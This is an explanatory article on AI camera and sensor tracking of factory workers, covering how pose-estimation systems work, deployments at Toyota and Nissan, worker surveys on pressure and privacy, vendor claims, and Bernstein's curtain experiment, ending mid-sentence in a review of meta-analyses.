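# Worker privacy and human tracking in AI-assisted manufacturing: objections, refusals and safeguards

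## What is human tracking on a production line?

Human tracking is the automatic recording and interpretation of where workers are, how they move or what they are doing. On a production line, the equipment can be a camera above the workstation, a tablet that times each job or a motion sensor on the worker's back. Manufacturers install it to raise productivity, improve product quality and prevent injuries, and one system often serves all three purposes.

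Factory work was measured long before today's tracking equipment existed. At the beginning of the twentieth century Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", divided jobs into their smallest units and set the worker's pace from above. Engineers stood beside the line and timed a few rounds of a task. Eric Danziger, chief executive of Invisible AI, a US company that sells camera systems to carmakers, says the usual sample is five examples or maybe twenty, according to MotorBiscuit's *Toyota to Implement New AI Technology at Plants to Help Prevent Injuries*. A camera that runs all day can cover thousands, across every shift and operator.

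Artificial intelligence software can process recorded video to find a worker's joints and recognise actions. This turns the video into numbers that a manager with no time to watch it can sort and compare. If software also assigns, times or scores work, or disciplines workers, the practice is algorithmic management. A factory can track workers without it. Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026), in a working paper for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, treat monitoring as separate from algorithmic management. They also distinguish tracking bodies, through video cameras, wearable sensors and satellite positioning, from monitoring what people do on computers. Production workers can be subject to both, since the tablet that shows them their next job may also time it.

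### The main kinds of system

Fixed cameras film whoever works at a workstation. Many now come with pose estimation, software that finds the positions of a person's joints in an image. These systems can produce three kinds of record: the video, skeleton data (the joint positions without the picture), and measurements calculated from the joint positions, such as the angle of the back or the time a work step took. An employer may keep all three or only the measurements.

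Tablets and screens at the workstation record when a worker opens and closes a work order, which shows how long the job took. Many factories also record piece counts, stoppages and defective parts. For *Digital Surveillance and Algorithmic Management in the Metal Industry*, Öngel (2026) asked 665 Turkish metalworkers what the systems in their factories collect about them. About 65 per cent named production volume and work pace, 37 per cent stoppages and the length of breaks, and 23 per cent the number of defective parts. If a worker logs in by name, the tablet's record is more personal than a blurred video, even though it contains no images.

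Location tags are small radio transmitters in a badge, a wristband or a vehicle. Fixed receivers pick up the signal and produce a list of places and times. Software can use that list to work out how long someone stayed at a station, how far they walked and how often they left the line.

Wearable sensors measure movement on the body itself, so they don't need a clear line of sight. *Wearable Technologies* (2024), a US Government Accountability Office report for the Senate, describes ergonomic sensors that detect postures or motions that could cause injury. More elaborate systems use full-body suits, like those used by film studios, to record the position and orientation of every major joint many times a second. Researchers have also used wearables to collect heart rates from real line workers.

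Head cameras film from the worker's own viewpoint. The footage, also called egocentric data, captures fine hand movements well, along with tools, screens and any colleague the wearer looks at. Technology companies want it mainly to train robots, which is why some garment workers in India have been asked to wear the cameras.

### From image to score

*A vision-based framework for human behavior understanding in industrial assembly lines* (Papoutsakis, Bakalos and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail a camera system built around car-door assembly, with support from a Stellantis research centre in Melfi, Italy. Real line workers did the job on an experimental line with a moving conveyor and three workstations. Each task cycle, or one round of the job, took about four minutes.

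Tracking starts with camera images. Two cameras faced each workstation, one from either side, on rods 1.85 metres high. They recorded colour and depth (the distance from the camera to each point) at 30 frames per second, so a four-minute cycle yields about 7,200 frames from each camera.

Next, one program marks 25 joints as points on the flat image, and a second uses those points to estimate the three-dimensional positions and angles of 15 joints. Car doors and other people often hide part of the worker, so the software uses the camera view in which it has found more than half of the joints with reasonable confidence. If several people are in the picture, it picks the skeleton closest to the cart that carries the door. This means a colleague who walks past also goes through the first stage of analysis, even though nobody wants data about them.

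The software then shifts the coordinates so that the base of the spine is at (0, 0). The shifted coordinates give the shape of the body wherever the worker stands in the workstation. The software can use them to calculate how far the trunk leans or how high the elbows are.

The use of these numbers depends on what the software compares them with. Papoutsakis and colleagues first compared them with postures from the European Assembly Worksheet, a checklist that ergonomists use to judge physical strain. Their software analysed eight seconds of movement at a time and matched each stretch to one of seven postures, including "bend forward" and "strongly bend forward". A posture had to last at least four seconds to count.

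Commercial systems tend to compare each work cycle with a reference cycle, which is one correct performance of the job. Fox News reported that Invisible AI's cameras need to scan only a single correct cycle before they can detect deviations from it. Finally, the system produces an alert about one event or a score for a shift, and the employer decides whether it goes to the worker, a team leader, an engineer or head office.

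Papoutsakis and colleagues measured the errors in camera tracking by having some of the workers wear a motion-capture suit that recorded 24 joints at 60 frames per second. The camera's estimates of joint positions were off by 138 millimetres on average, with larger errors for the hands (172 millimetres) than for the neck (98 millimetres). The system classified postures with an average accuracy of 77 per cent, but when it reported a strong forward bend it was right only 22 per cent of the time. The study had just 25 recorded cycles, and the researchers did not train the joint-finding software on their own factory footage. A vendor with more data may do better, but an employer should know figures like these before acting on a single alert.

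### One bend, two uses

The arithmetic behind a bend angle is simple. Take a side view of a worker with the hip at (0, 0) and the shoulder at (0.35 m, 0.50 m), which means that the shoulder is 35 centimetres in front of the hip and 50 centimetres above it. In a person who stands upright, the shoulder is directly over the hip. The forward bend is the angle between the vertical and the line from hip to shoulder:

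angle = arctan(0.35 / 0.50) = arctan(0.70) ≈ 35 degrees

Only the ratio of the two distances matters, so the formula works for both tall and short workers. But it is sensitive to small errors. If the software places the shoulder 10 centimetres too far forward, about the average shoulder error Papoutsakis and colleagues found, the calculated angle rises to 42 degrees. If it places the shoulder 10 centimetres too far back, the angle falls to 27 degrees, and an employer's alert set at 30 degrees would miss the bend.

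The software repeats the calculation for every frame to produce a curve of the angle over time. If the worker bends at second 12 of the cycle to take a part from a low bin and straightens up at second 18, an ergonomist can see that the bend lasted six seconds, long enough to count as a strained posture. With a four-minute cycle, the bend recurs 15 times an hour and adds up to 12 minutes in an eight-hour shift, so it may be sensible to raise the bin.

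If the reference cycle has the same bend running from second 10 to second 13, the worker started two seconds late, took twice as long as the standard allows and finished five seconds behind. These differences are enough to calculate a pace score. The camera, joints and angles are the same as in the injury calculation, and the employer has changed only the comparison. The low bin may have caused the delay, but the score doesn't show that.

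Papoutsakis and colleagues built both uses into one system. One model classified postures, and a second used the joint data and the position of the car door to identify which stage of the assembly the worker had reached. The second model separated the stages well, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Some companies have used tracking to measure workers' pace. Around 2020, the car-parts maker Denso used cameras from the startup Drishti at its factory in Battle Creek, Michigan. According to *Eyes on the Assembly Line*, the system timed each task and alerted managers to significant deviations from the norm. Workers saw their own figures live, with a smiley face if they were ahead of schedule and a frown if they fell behind.

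### Cameras aimed at products and cameras aimed at people

Many AI cameras in factories inspect products. At Roper Corp., a GE Appliances plant in rural Georgia, cameras and sensors check ovens and cooktops for mistakes. If a camera detects the wrong gasket on an oven, the system stops that part of the line and plays loud music to summon staff, according to NPR's *It can outthink me* (2026). NPR's account doesn't mention any analysis of workers' posture or movements.

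Data about products can still be traced to individual workers. GE Appliances gathers data from its nine major plants on one platform. From headquarters in Kentucky, its vice president of manufacturing can see how each plant is running, down to the workstation, including which machines are down, which parts the plant is scrapping and how many appliances need repair. Where one person staffs a workstation for a whole shift, the station's defect rate is also that person's defect rate. The company has also begun to use AI to plan staffing, and it moves workers to other tasks when one part of a plant needs fewer of them. A camera that inspects gaskets raises fewer privacy questions than one that monitors workers' posture, but an employer can narrow that difference by combining the inspection records with the shift roster.

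In May 2022 Toyota's North American manufacturing arm announced that it would install Invisible AI's cameras to track workers' movements. Garduño (2022) reported in *Toyota Implements AI in North American Manufacturing Operations* that the body-motion data would be used to help prevent both simple defects and high-stress injuries. MotorBiscuit described plans to give each workstation a self-contained device with a camera, a processor and a terabyte of storage. The device follows 17 joint movements and detects worker errors without facial recognition, although MotorBiscuit lists eye movements among the things it can track. The first big site was the plant in Princeton, Indiana, where Toyota planned to install 500 units to cover half of the renovated facilities.

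Team managers at Toyota can pull a report for each shift. A Toyota vice president said that production employees were helping to anonymise the videos "outside of their immediate production level", which implies that people at that level see recognisable footage. This fits a Fox News report on the product a year after the announcement, which said that the software could blur faces but the system was not fully anonymous, because it was meant to give direct feedback. By then the cameras held two months of recordings.

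Another common assurance is about where the video goes. Cambridge Future Tech's *invisible ai*, an investor's page about the company, states that all video stays on the device and that no data leaves the customer's firewall. That guards against outsiders but does not limit what the customer's own managers can look up, and theirs is usually the access that matters to a worker on the line.

Nissan runs a similar system at its assembly plant in Canton, Mississippi, where 3,200 people build the Frontier pickup and the Altima saloon. The cameras identify joints and body angles, and Nissan compares each job with what it calls the "golden cycle", which sets the order and timing of the steps and how the worker should move. Carscoops' *Nissan’s AI Cameras Now Watch How American Factory Workers Bend And Walk*, drawing on a Business Insider report of August 2026, describes flags for bending too far,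 holding an awkward position too long and doing the steps in a different order. The first two flags concern the worker's health, while the third concerns how closely the worker follows the prescribed method.

Managers and engineers look into the flags and may coach the employee, move them to other jobs or change the workstation. Chi Amaechi, a process engineer at the plant, told the Clarion Ledger that staff can "talk with them and show them the proper angle to use", a remark repeated in PYMNTS's *Nissan Turns Factory AI Into a Comeback Strategy*. He said Nissan first looked at the system for training and efficiency and later discovered its value for ergonomics. Nissan credits the system with a share of what it says is $34 million in health-related savings. As of August 2026, Canton was the only Nissan plant with the system, and the company intended to extend it to Smyrna, Tennessee.

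### Four legal terms

Disputes over these systems, especially in Europe, often depend on a few terms from data-protection and labour law. Personal data is information about an identified or identifiable person, so joint positions without a face still qualify if the workstation and shift roster identify one worker. Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. Purpose limitation means an organisation may not reuse personal data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. A works council is a body elected by employees that has legal rights to be consulted or to agree on workplace matters.

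Nissan's history shows why purpose limitation is hard to apply to cameras. The company first used them for efficiency and later for ergonomics, a change many workers would welcome. An employer could as easily switch from checking ergonomics to checking pace, and workers would notice no new equipment. Lawyers and unions call this gradual spread of uses function creep.

### How common is it?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how common camera tracking is in factories. The surveys measure different things, and their results range from 7 to 90 per cent.

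The lowest figure comes from *First findings of the Fourth European Survey of Enterprises*, by EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency. The survey covered 41,458 workplaces with at least five staff in 30 countries between May and October 2024. In the EU, 7 per cent of workplaces used machines, systems or computers that monitor workers' performance or behaviour. The share was 15 per cent in transport and storage, and the first findings include no separate figure for manufacturing. These are percentages of workplaces rather than workers, so a workshop with six employees counts as much as a car plant with thousands.

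Surveys of individuals produce higher numbers. Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, reports in *A new world of work* that 17 per cent of European workers across all sectors say a computer programme monitors their performance to a large or some extent. In the United States, Equitable Growth (2024) surveyed nearly 1,300 workers, and more than two-thirds reported some automated monitoring. The highest figure is in the OECD's *AI and work*, where 90 per cent of American managers said their firms provide at least one of 15 algorithmic management tools. The share was between 76 and 81 per cent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Because the list of tools is so broad, these figures can include firms that have no cameras on the shop floor.

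By contrast, ITIF's *How Data-Rich Workplaces Can Improve Worker Safety, Health, and Experience* (2025) reports that US companies have been slow to adopt new workplace technology and that the adopters are mostly large manufacturers. ITIF is a think tank that objects to regulating these tools only as surveillance. Its finding is compatible with the European gap between the share of workplaces that use tracking and the share of workers who are tracked, since a few large employers can employ many people.

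In March 2026, Öngel surveyed 665 workers in 109 unionised workplaces, from foundries to car suppliers, for Turkey's United Metalworkers' Union. When asked which systems monitor them, respondents most often named older equipment, with 49 per cent ticking turnstiles and card readers and 35 per cent the screens and counters on machines. Fewer ticked cameras (17 per cent), tablets or screens that time work orders (15 per cent) or performance scoring (14 per cent). Only 5 per cent reported tracking of their movements between units, and 4 per cent reported a tracked vehicle, a smartwatch or a sensor vest.

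These are workers' perceptions in one union's factories, and Öngel says explicitly that they are not an inventory of installed equipment. Some of the answers are inconsistent, since few respondents ticked movement tracking but 22 per cent believed that the systems record their location inside the factory. Colleagues in the same workplace gave different answers about what was monitoring them, and 23 per cent of all respondents did not know what data their employer collects or said that nobody had clearly explained it.

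## What do workers object to?

Workers mostly object to particular kinds of tracking and particular uses of the records. In Öngel's survey of 665 Turkish metalworkers, people who said they were monitored by cameras or tablets reported more pressure than their colleagues, while those who named turnstiles or time clocks did not.

Employers need some personal data to pay wages and log absences. Moore (2020), in *Data subjects, digital surveillance, AI and the future of work*, a study for the European Parliament, accepts much of this data processing as reasonable, but not every form of surveillance. She quotes a 2002 statement by the European Union's Data Protection Working Party, a group of national regulators, that workers "do not abandon their right to privacy and data protection" when they arrive at work each morning.

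Öngel's survey provides figures for most of the objections. The workers' union, Birleşik Metal-İş, published it, and respondents volunteered to answer it online. People with strong feelings about monitoring may have been more likely to take part, so the percentages describe the respondents, not Turkish metalworkers in general.

### Constant observation

Cameras appeal to employers because they can film a whole shift, while a supervisor walking the line sees each worker for a few minutes at a time. Optifye, a startup backed by the American investor Y Combinator, sells cameras that count in real time the pieces each workspace makes. In their pitch on Y Combinator's website, the founders describe the shop floor as a black box where each supervisor is responsible for more than 50 workers.

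In February 2025, an AI startup backed by Y Combinator caused an outcry with its launch video. The founders acted out a skit in which a boss shouts at a worker, addresses him by a number and says sarcastically that he is having a bad month, according to 404 Media's *Y Combinator Supports AI Startup Dehumanizing Factory Workers*. OECD's *Controversial AI Surveillance Demo Sparks Backlash* (2025) gives the number as 17. Y Combinator removed the video from its X account after the criticism, Gizmodo's *Watch This Startup Pitch Dystopian Sweatshop-Monitoring Software* reports. The video is evidence of how the founders pictured their product in use, but it does not come from a real factory.

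A Belgian car plant with about 7,000 workers tracks its operators without relying on cameras. Operators log in and out at every workstation and scan the code of the car in front of them, according to EU-OSHA's *Risks and opportunities of AI-based worker management systems*. Connected wrenches record the time, torque, number of turns and angle of the tool. The company can therefore trace which operator worked on which car and time some tasks to the millisecond.

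In the Turkish survey, 29 per cent of workers agreed that feeling constantly monitored causes them stress. Of the 634 who gave a valid answer on safety, 23 per cent said constant monitoring distracts them and raises the risk of an accident. Öngel's explanation is that a turnstile registers workers at the start and end of a shift, whereas a camera keeps them under surveillance throughout.

Some workers believe they are monitored even when they are not working. Among workers who said cameras monitor them, 56 per cent believed that their employer's systems measure stoppages and breaks, compared with 33 per cent of other workers. For recording voice and images, the figures were 14 and 2 per cent. In the whole sample, 15 per cent agreed that their toilet or break times are monitored, although only 4 per cent ticked a system for that purpose.

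At the Belgian plant, operators used to have 45 minutes of breaks in a shift and now have three breaks of 10 minutes. Workers voted for the change, which was unrelated to the software, though some contested the result. Outside team meetings, most operators have little or no time to talk to each other during a shift. When workers have this little private time, a camera in the break area or a log of toilet visits takes away much of it. A log could also point to an illness or pregnancy that the worker has not mentioned to anyone.

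### Health data

Some tracking systems are meant to assess workers' health. Researchers at Northwestern University in the US built one that estimates fatigue in manufacturing work. Popular Science's *Wearable sensors monitor factory worker fatigue in real time* describes six sensors on the torso and arms, two depth cameras that measure joint movement and a webcam that measures the intensity of movement. Machine-learning software analyzes the combined data for signs of strain and tiredness.

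The researchers want to prevent accidents, and there are good medical reasons to collect such data. Assembly, a trade magazine, describes a study in which wireless sensors recorded workers' heart and breathing data. Ergonomists' usual worksheets cover body parts, intensity and duration, but often miss the load on the heart. Physical work is linked to high blood pressure and coronary heart disease, though many people assume any physical activity is healthy.

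But a reading that can prevent an accident can also show an employer that one worker tires sooner than the rest of the team. In Belgium, an outside health service deals with workers on long-term sick leave, and data-protection and medical secrecy rules prevent it from telling the car company why they are absent. A fatigue sensor that reported to the employer would get around those rules, since a manager could guess at a heart condition or a bad back without seeing a medical file. EU-OSHA does not report any such sensors at the plant.

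Pesole and Cetrulo (2024), in *Digital technologies for worker management*, compared the Belgian plant with a 49-employee parts supplier in southern Italy. They describe software that can build a risk profile of each worker from health checks and the probability of future illness. An employer could use the profile to adapt a workstation. They also warn that older or disabled workers may be less likely to receive a production bonus if the software ignores differences in age and health. The Italian supplier has started a project with a local hospital on "smart shirts", which detect the most strenuous movements at a workstation, partly because its workforce is ageing.

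### Function creep

Workers cannot tell from the equipment whether the employer will use the data for safety or for pace. Of the 647 Turkish metalworkers who gave a valid answer, 21 per cent agreed that monitoring in the name of "occupational safety" really tracks how much they work. Their union had opposed wearable location trackers on similar grounds in 2020, when employers wanted to introduce them because of the pandemic.

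The argument about function creep applies even to a company that starts with good intentions. The Belgian car company has a policy of using its data to solve problems and not as a "stick" against workers. EU-OSHA traces the policy to the company's culture, its spending on training and a shortage of labour. But management made the policy and can withdraw it, and the labour shortage can end. If the policy were withdrawn, the company would still hold years of performance data linked to individual operators.

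There is limited evidence that employers use safety data against workers. EU-OSHA found no case of managers doing so at the Belgian plant. In Turkey, 14 per cent of respondents said that their risk of dismissal had increased, but this fear concerned the systems as a whole and does not show that an employer used safety data to punish anyone. Reuse can also benefit workers, as when Nissan later used its cameras for ergonomics.

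In *Türkiye* (2026), an article by the global union federation IndustriALL, Öngel said that employers must not use safety data to measure pace or score performance. Otherwise, he said, "the worker's health becomes an argument used against them". His proposal would still allow an employer to use production data to make a job less strenuous.

### Pace and craft

The Belgian plant finishes a car about every 60 seconds. Planners divide each job into single movements, such as taking a step or picking up a part, and software gives each movement a time in units of 36 milliseconds. A 60-second cycle contains about 1,667 units, so a job of 1,500 units fills 90 per cent of it. Managers can set a station's workload at, below or above 100 per cent of its capacity.

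The times describe what EU-OSHA calls a "virtual average operator", a statistical figure that matches no real person. A load that suits one worker will be too heavy for another, and the plant does not systematically check who is struggling. The company's output rose by almost a third in two decades.

In the Turkish survey, 18 per cent said that the pace set by software is very difficult to keep up with and not humane. Of the 649 with a valid answer, 33 per cent said that pressure to work fast sometimes makes them break safety rules. The second figure is more alarming, but the statement did not mention software or tracking. Assembly-line workers were under pressure to work fast before factories installed cameras, so the answers do not show how much of the pressure is new.

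Workers also complain about the loss of craft judgement. On the Belgian line, planners fix the order of the movements, and operators have almost no room to improvise. Some logistics workers also get instructions from software, through a headset or lights, on what to pick up next. In Turkey, 22 per cent of respondents said that instructions on a screen had replaced their craft skill, and 17 per cent said they could not draw on their experience when a problem came up. The practice extends beyond car plants, and 16 per cent of European workers told Eurofound that a computer program allocates their tasks to a large or some extent.

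Some workers also fear that machines will acquire their skills. In the Turkish survey, 15 per cent said they were afraid of losing their work to a robot or software. Indian factory workers have resisted head cameras for that reason, according to *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements* (Yadav, 2026).

Some workers find the instructions helpful. Logistics operators at the Belgian plant told EU-OSHA's researcher that the voice and light signals help them avoid mistakes. Some of their team leaders disagreed, saying operators who depend on the signals too much stop paying attention, which can lead to mistakes or even accidents. At the Italian supplier, operators felt more independent because they could look up their assignments on a monitor without asking a supervisor, although the production manager still decided who did what.

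### Decisions workers cannot check

Logistics operators using the Belgian headsets have to confirm each task by voice. If the factory is too noisy or the speech recognition needs recalibration, the system does not register the reply, and the operator cannot finish the task. If managers see only how long the task took, the delay will look like slow work. One operator reported still hearing the system's voice after work and having trouble sleeping when new to the job.

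Fifty-six per cent of the Turkish respondents said they do not know how the systems that assess them reach their decisions, and 26 per cent said they know exactly. Asked whether they have a performance score, 24 per cent said yes, 43 per cent said no and 33 per cent did not know.

Of the 158 workers who have a score, 101 said it affects their wage, bonus or continued employment at least in part. In the full sample, 18 per cent said they have no chance to object to an unjust decision by the system or get it corrected. Öngel argues that workers cannot contest a score without knowing the criteria behind it. Pesole and Cetrulo add that, besides an explanation, workers or their representatives need a way to influence these systems and, if necessary, prohibit their use.

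### Which systems go with more pressure?

Öngel studied which equipment workers experience as pressure. Of his respondents, 89 per cent were men. Besides the turnstiles, machine screens, cameras and tablets already described, 31 per cent said that a time-and-attendance system monitors them and 18 per cent named handheld terminals or barcode scanners. Workers named two systems on average. When asked what the systems collect, 22 per cent mentioned performance scores and 4 per cent mentioned audio and video.

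He then combined the ratings of 13 statements, each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), into one score for "digital Taylorism", his name for Taylor's scientific management carried out with sensors and software. The statements cover pace, stress, safety, skill and fear of dismissal. IndustriALL presents the results as differences in stress, but only one statement uses that word, so "pressure" is a better label. The average score was 2.48, below the midpoint of 3.

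The table compares workers who said a system monitors them with workers who did not. The last column gives the difference divided by the typical spread of scores among workers. By convention, researchers call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| System | Workers who named it | Their pressure score | Score of other workers | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tablet or screen that assigns and times work orders | 102 | 2.72 | 2.43 | 0.35 |
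| Camera | 110 | 2.67 | 2.44 | 0.29 |
| Performance scoring | 95 | 2.58 | 2.46 | 0.15 |
| Screens and counters on machines | 232 | 2.50 | 2.46 | 0.05 |
| Turnstile or card reader | 327 | 2.50 | 2.46 | 0.04 |
| Time-and-attendance system | 204 | 2.45 | 2.49 | −0.05 |

Only the differences for tablets and cameras are statistically significant, and both are modest. The number of systems a worker named has little relationship to pressure. Workers who named one system scored 2.39 on average, and those who named four or more scored 2.55. The correlation was 0.07, so the number of systems accounts for about 0.5 per cent of the variation in pressure.

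Tablets and machine screens are useful to compare because both can measure pace. Of the workers who named machine screens, 85 per cent said that the systems measure their output and pace, yet their pressure score was almost the same as everyone else's. Öngel suggests that this is because a machine screen shows a target that everyone at the station shares, while a tablet gives one worker a task, an order and a time limit. The answers about skill fit this reading. Among workers with tablets, 33 per cent said that their craft had lost its value, compared with 20 per cent of the others. The figure was 22 per cent both for workers who named machine screens and for those who did not.

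Cameras seem to work differently. Workers who named them were no more likely than others to say that the systems measure production speed, but 44 per cent said that the systems record their location, against 17 per cent of the others. Öngel concludes that pressure comes from equipment that follows an individual, though he acknowledges that the data do not prove this interpretation. Performance scoring fits it less well. Scores also track individuals, but the difference was small and not statistically significant, perhaps because only 95 workers named such a system.

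### Why do better-informed workers report more pressure?

Öngel found that workers who said they understood the systems that assess them reported more pressure, not less. He asked workers whether they know exactly how these systems reach their decisions. The average pressure score was 2.04 among the 166 who strongly disagreed, and it rose with every step of the scale to 3.23 among the 65 who strongly agreed. The correlation of 0.53 was the strongest in the survey, and it barely weakened when Öngel took account of how many systems monitor each worker.

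He offers two possible explanations. The first is that understanding how the software calculates a score makes workers recognise its influence on their working day, while colleagues who do not understand it report less pressure without being under less. The second is that workers who are already under pressure make more effort to find out how the system judges them. The survey collected all its answers at one point in time, so it cannot show whether the knowledge or the pressure came first.

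Other explanations are possible. Some workers may be more critical of their conditions in general, as Öngel acknowledges. The people whom software assesses most closely also probably know most about it and feel most pressure from it, which a count of systems would not capture. Some respondents may also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given. Workers with high pressure scores were also more inclined to agree that monitoring prevents accidents than those with low scores (2.82 against 2.36 out of 5), which is odd if they see it only as a burden. Öngel thinks that people in close contact with the systems simply hold firmer opinions, both favourable and unfavourable.

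He argues for more transparency because workers need to know the rules before they can dispute them, though he does not claim that it would relieve pressure. Respondents seem to agree that workers need to know the rules. When asked what the union should do, 61 per cent wanted it to find out which data employers collect and explain this clearly. Among the workers under most pressure, the figure was 69 per cent, and 58 per cent of that group wanted to stop employers from using the data as grounds for dismissal.

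### Workers who do not mind

Many respondents reported little trouble. Öngel sorted 649 respondents into three groups, and the largest, with 48 per cent, had low scores on pace, safety and skill. Another 28 per cent had middling scores except on the feeling that safety systems had become a means of control. The remaining 23 per cent scored high on everything. No more than 34 per cent agreed with any of the 13 statements. That was the share who said that the pace and the monitoring leave them mentally exhausted at the end of the day.

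Some workers also accept employers' main justification for monitoring. Of the 644 who gave a valid answer, 26 per cent agreed that digital measurement and monitoring are effective in preventing accidents, while 54 per cent disagreed. These figures measure workers' opinions, not whether monitoring prevents accidents.

At the Belgian car plant, none of the operators interviewed seemed to mind the data collection, and they welcomed the data as an objective standard for judging their work. Workers at the Italian supplier were also positive and felt the data let them report problems with quality and ergonomics. But each case study drew on interviews with only three operators. EU-OSHA's case study warns that the Belgian interviews may have missed the people who suffered most, since some were on sick leave and about twenty workers leave the company every week. It also suggests that staff may not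 fully understand how much data the company holds or how the company could misuse it.

### What do larger surveys show?

Independent evidence comes from a telephone survey of more than 70,000 people in all 27 EU countries, carried out for the European Commission in late 2024 and early 2025. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), 14 per cent of workers said their employer monitors their activities through cameras. Manufacturing has high levels of both "physical monitoring" (cameras, sensors and vehicle tracking) and software that assigns shifts and gives instructions. About 7 per cent of all EU workers are subject to both.

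Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and Wright (2025), in *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in Europe*, found that some combinations of monitoring and algorithmic management have no significant implications for working conditions. The combinations that should worry factory workers are those common in manual work, which are associated with worse conditions.

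Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani used the same survey to separate the effect of monitoring from that of algorithmic management. Workers whose employers tracked them with cameras, wearable sensors or satellite positioning reported less autonomy, more intense work and more unsocial hours, whether or not software also managed them. Monitoring of computer activity had modest or neutral links with job quality.

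These results agree with Öngel's finding that cameras are associated with more pressure than turnstiles are, and they come from a much larger sample, not selected by a union. They share a weakness with his survey, however, because employers may install cameras and sensors most often where work is already tightly timed, as on a car assembly line, and a single round of interviews cannot show how much of the strain existed before the tracking began.

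## Does monitoring make work safer or more productive?

Employers and vendors report large gains from tracking workers, but the figures they publish lack a comparison group. Two independent reviews that combine dozens of studies find that electronic monitoring has little or no average effect on performance and slightly raises stress. The few field tests of posture alerts are small, and their results conflict. In one experiment, lines in a phone factory produced more after a curtain hid them from view.

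### What employers and vendors report

A camera that records every work cycle can catch problems that an occasional audit misses. Engineers can spot a parts bin that is set too low before anyone is injured. A supervisor can replay the moment a part went in wrongly to see what caused the defect. New workers can compare their own movements with the correct sequence. Carscoops describes this as particularly useful at Nissan's plant in Canton, where experienced employees are retiring and the company cannot quickly replace what they know.

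The $34 million in savings at Canton is Nissan's own figure. The company credits the cameras with only a share of it, and the published accounts don't give the size of that share or the period the savings cover. They also don't compare Canton with Nissan's Smyrna plant, which did not have the system.

*How a Leading Automotive Cut Repairs by 58%, Downtime by 41%* (2025), by the vendor Invisible AI, describes two production lines at the US plant of an unnamed carmaker.

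| Outcome | Reported change | Claimed value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety incidents | down 36% | $1.65 million |
| Repairs | down 58% | over $137,000 |
| Downtime per shift | down 41% | over $684,000 |
| Workload, after rebalancing the line | down 33% | $1.18 million in "savings potential" |

Invisible AI's advertised total of $2.47 million a year is the sum of the first three values and excludes the labour savings. Two-thirds of it comes from safety, the hardest figure to check because the company gives neither the number of incidents nor the length of the periods it compared. Two lines may have few incidents in a year, so a large percentage reduction could be due to chance. For example, a fall from 11 incidents to 7 would be a 36 per cent reduction, but if 18 incidents were divided at random between two equal periods, the split would be at least that uneven 48 per cent of the time.

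Invisible AI also doesn't explain how the 58 per cent in its headline relates to its repair figures. The share of cars needing repair off the line fell from 4.5 to 0.9 per cent, a drop of 80 per cent.

The case study has no control lines. According to Invisible AI, the carmaker came to it with "growing operational challenges" on these two lines. Lines having an unusually bad year tend to improve somewhat whatever their managers do, and the carmaker may have made other changes at the same time. Vendors also choose which customers to write about.

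### The curtain experiment

Ethan Bernstein, a Harvard researcher, did have a comparison group in *The Transparency Paradox* (2012). He studied a 14,000-person plant in southern China, then the second-largest phone factory in the world. Managers could see across the whole floor and believed this helped them learn and keep control.

Bernstein first placed three Chinese-born students on the lines as ordinary operators, and only three senior managers knew who they were. The students learned that operators were hiding ways of working that were faster than the official method. On some lines, a lookout warned the others when a manager approached, and everyone switched to the slower official method.

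Bernstein had planned to make the lines more visible for the experiment. Engineers hung a curtain between two lines to keep the test groups apart, and an operator told one of Bernstein's students that curtains all around the line would be better. "We could be so much more productive if they did that," the operator said. Bernstein adopted her idea instead of his own.

From late June to the end of November 2009, curtains surrounded two randomly chosen lines that made USB data cards. Each line had a day shift and a night shift, which gave four line-shifts behind curtains and 28 in the open. Bernstein measured defect-free units per hour. The curtained lines went from 216.0 to 240.0, while the others went from 219.1 to 218.2. To estimate the curtain's effect, he subtracted the change in the open lines from the change in the curtained ones:

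(240.0 − 216.0) − (218.2 − 219.1) = 24.0 + 0.9 = 24.9 units per hour

The gain is about 11.5 per cent, and Bernstein puts the effect at up to 10–15 per cent. When he allows for lasting differences between individual lines, his estimates fall to between 14.5 and 16.7 units, or 7 to 8 per cent. All his estimates are positive and statistically significant.

People sometimes work harder because they know researchers are studying them. Bernstein could check for this because the night shift thought the curtains were for something the day shift was doing. The night shift's output rose more than the day shift's, from 212 to 247 units per hour compared with 220 to 233.

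Operators gave three reasons for the improvement and rated them as about equally important:

- They could fix small problems themselves. Before the curtain, one bottleneck drew managers' attention at once, but the line then waited two hours for the engineer who could authorise a repair. Behind the curtain, operators moved to wherever work was piling up and learned their neighbours' jobs.
- They could try out ideas before defending them to management. The students counted 16 innovations in the first week. On one line, operators copied down English error messages they could not read, and a line supporter had them translated and posted beside the computer.
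- They wasted less time on hiding and on interruptions. Before, passing staff would stop to chat or pick up a finished card, and an operator then had to make sure that nobody broke it or walked off with it.

Even with the curtain, the factory's computers still recorded each line's output, and managers could walk in whenever they wanted. The experiment is therefore evidence against constantly observing how people work, but not against measuring what they produce. AI cameras that compare every cycle with a reference cycle bring back the kind of observation that the curtain removed. Nissan's system, for example, flags steps done in a different order, though the operators in China increased output partly by departing from the official method.

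Bernstein studied one factory, with only two pairs of shifts behind curtains. He could not remove the curtains to see whether output fell again, because managers didn't want changes in the busy season, and by the new year the products had changed and more than half of the operators had left. His result applies to privacy for a group. He cites research on supermarket cashiers who worked faster in direct sight of more productive colleagues, so hiding individuals from each other might have a different effect.

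### What reviews of the research find

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into an average. The two described here give that average as a correlation, which is 0 when monitoring and an outcome are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. By convention, researchers call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium.

The 2020 draft of *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues) covered 73 independent samples with 17,512 people. The later journal version has different numbers. In the draft, monitored people did slightly better at their assigned tasks than unmonitored people (0.11). On a broader measure that includes learning and helping colleagues, the difference was 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.19 with stress. This correlation appeared in every kind of monitoring with enough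 studies to check, although the estimate for safety monitoring (0.16, from four samples) was too uncertain to rule out zero.

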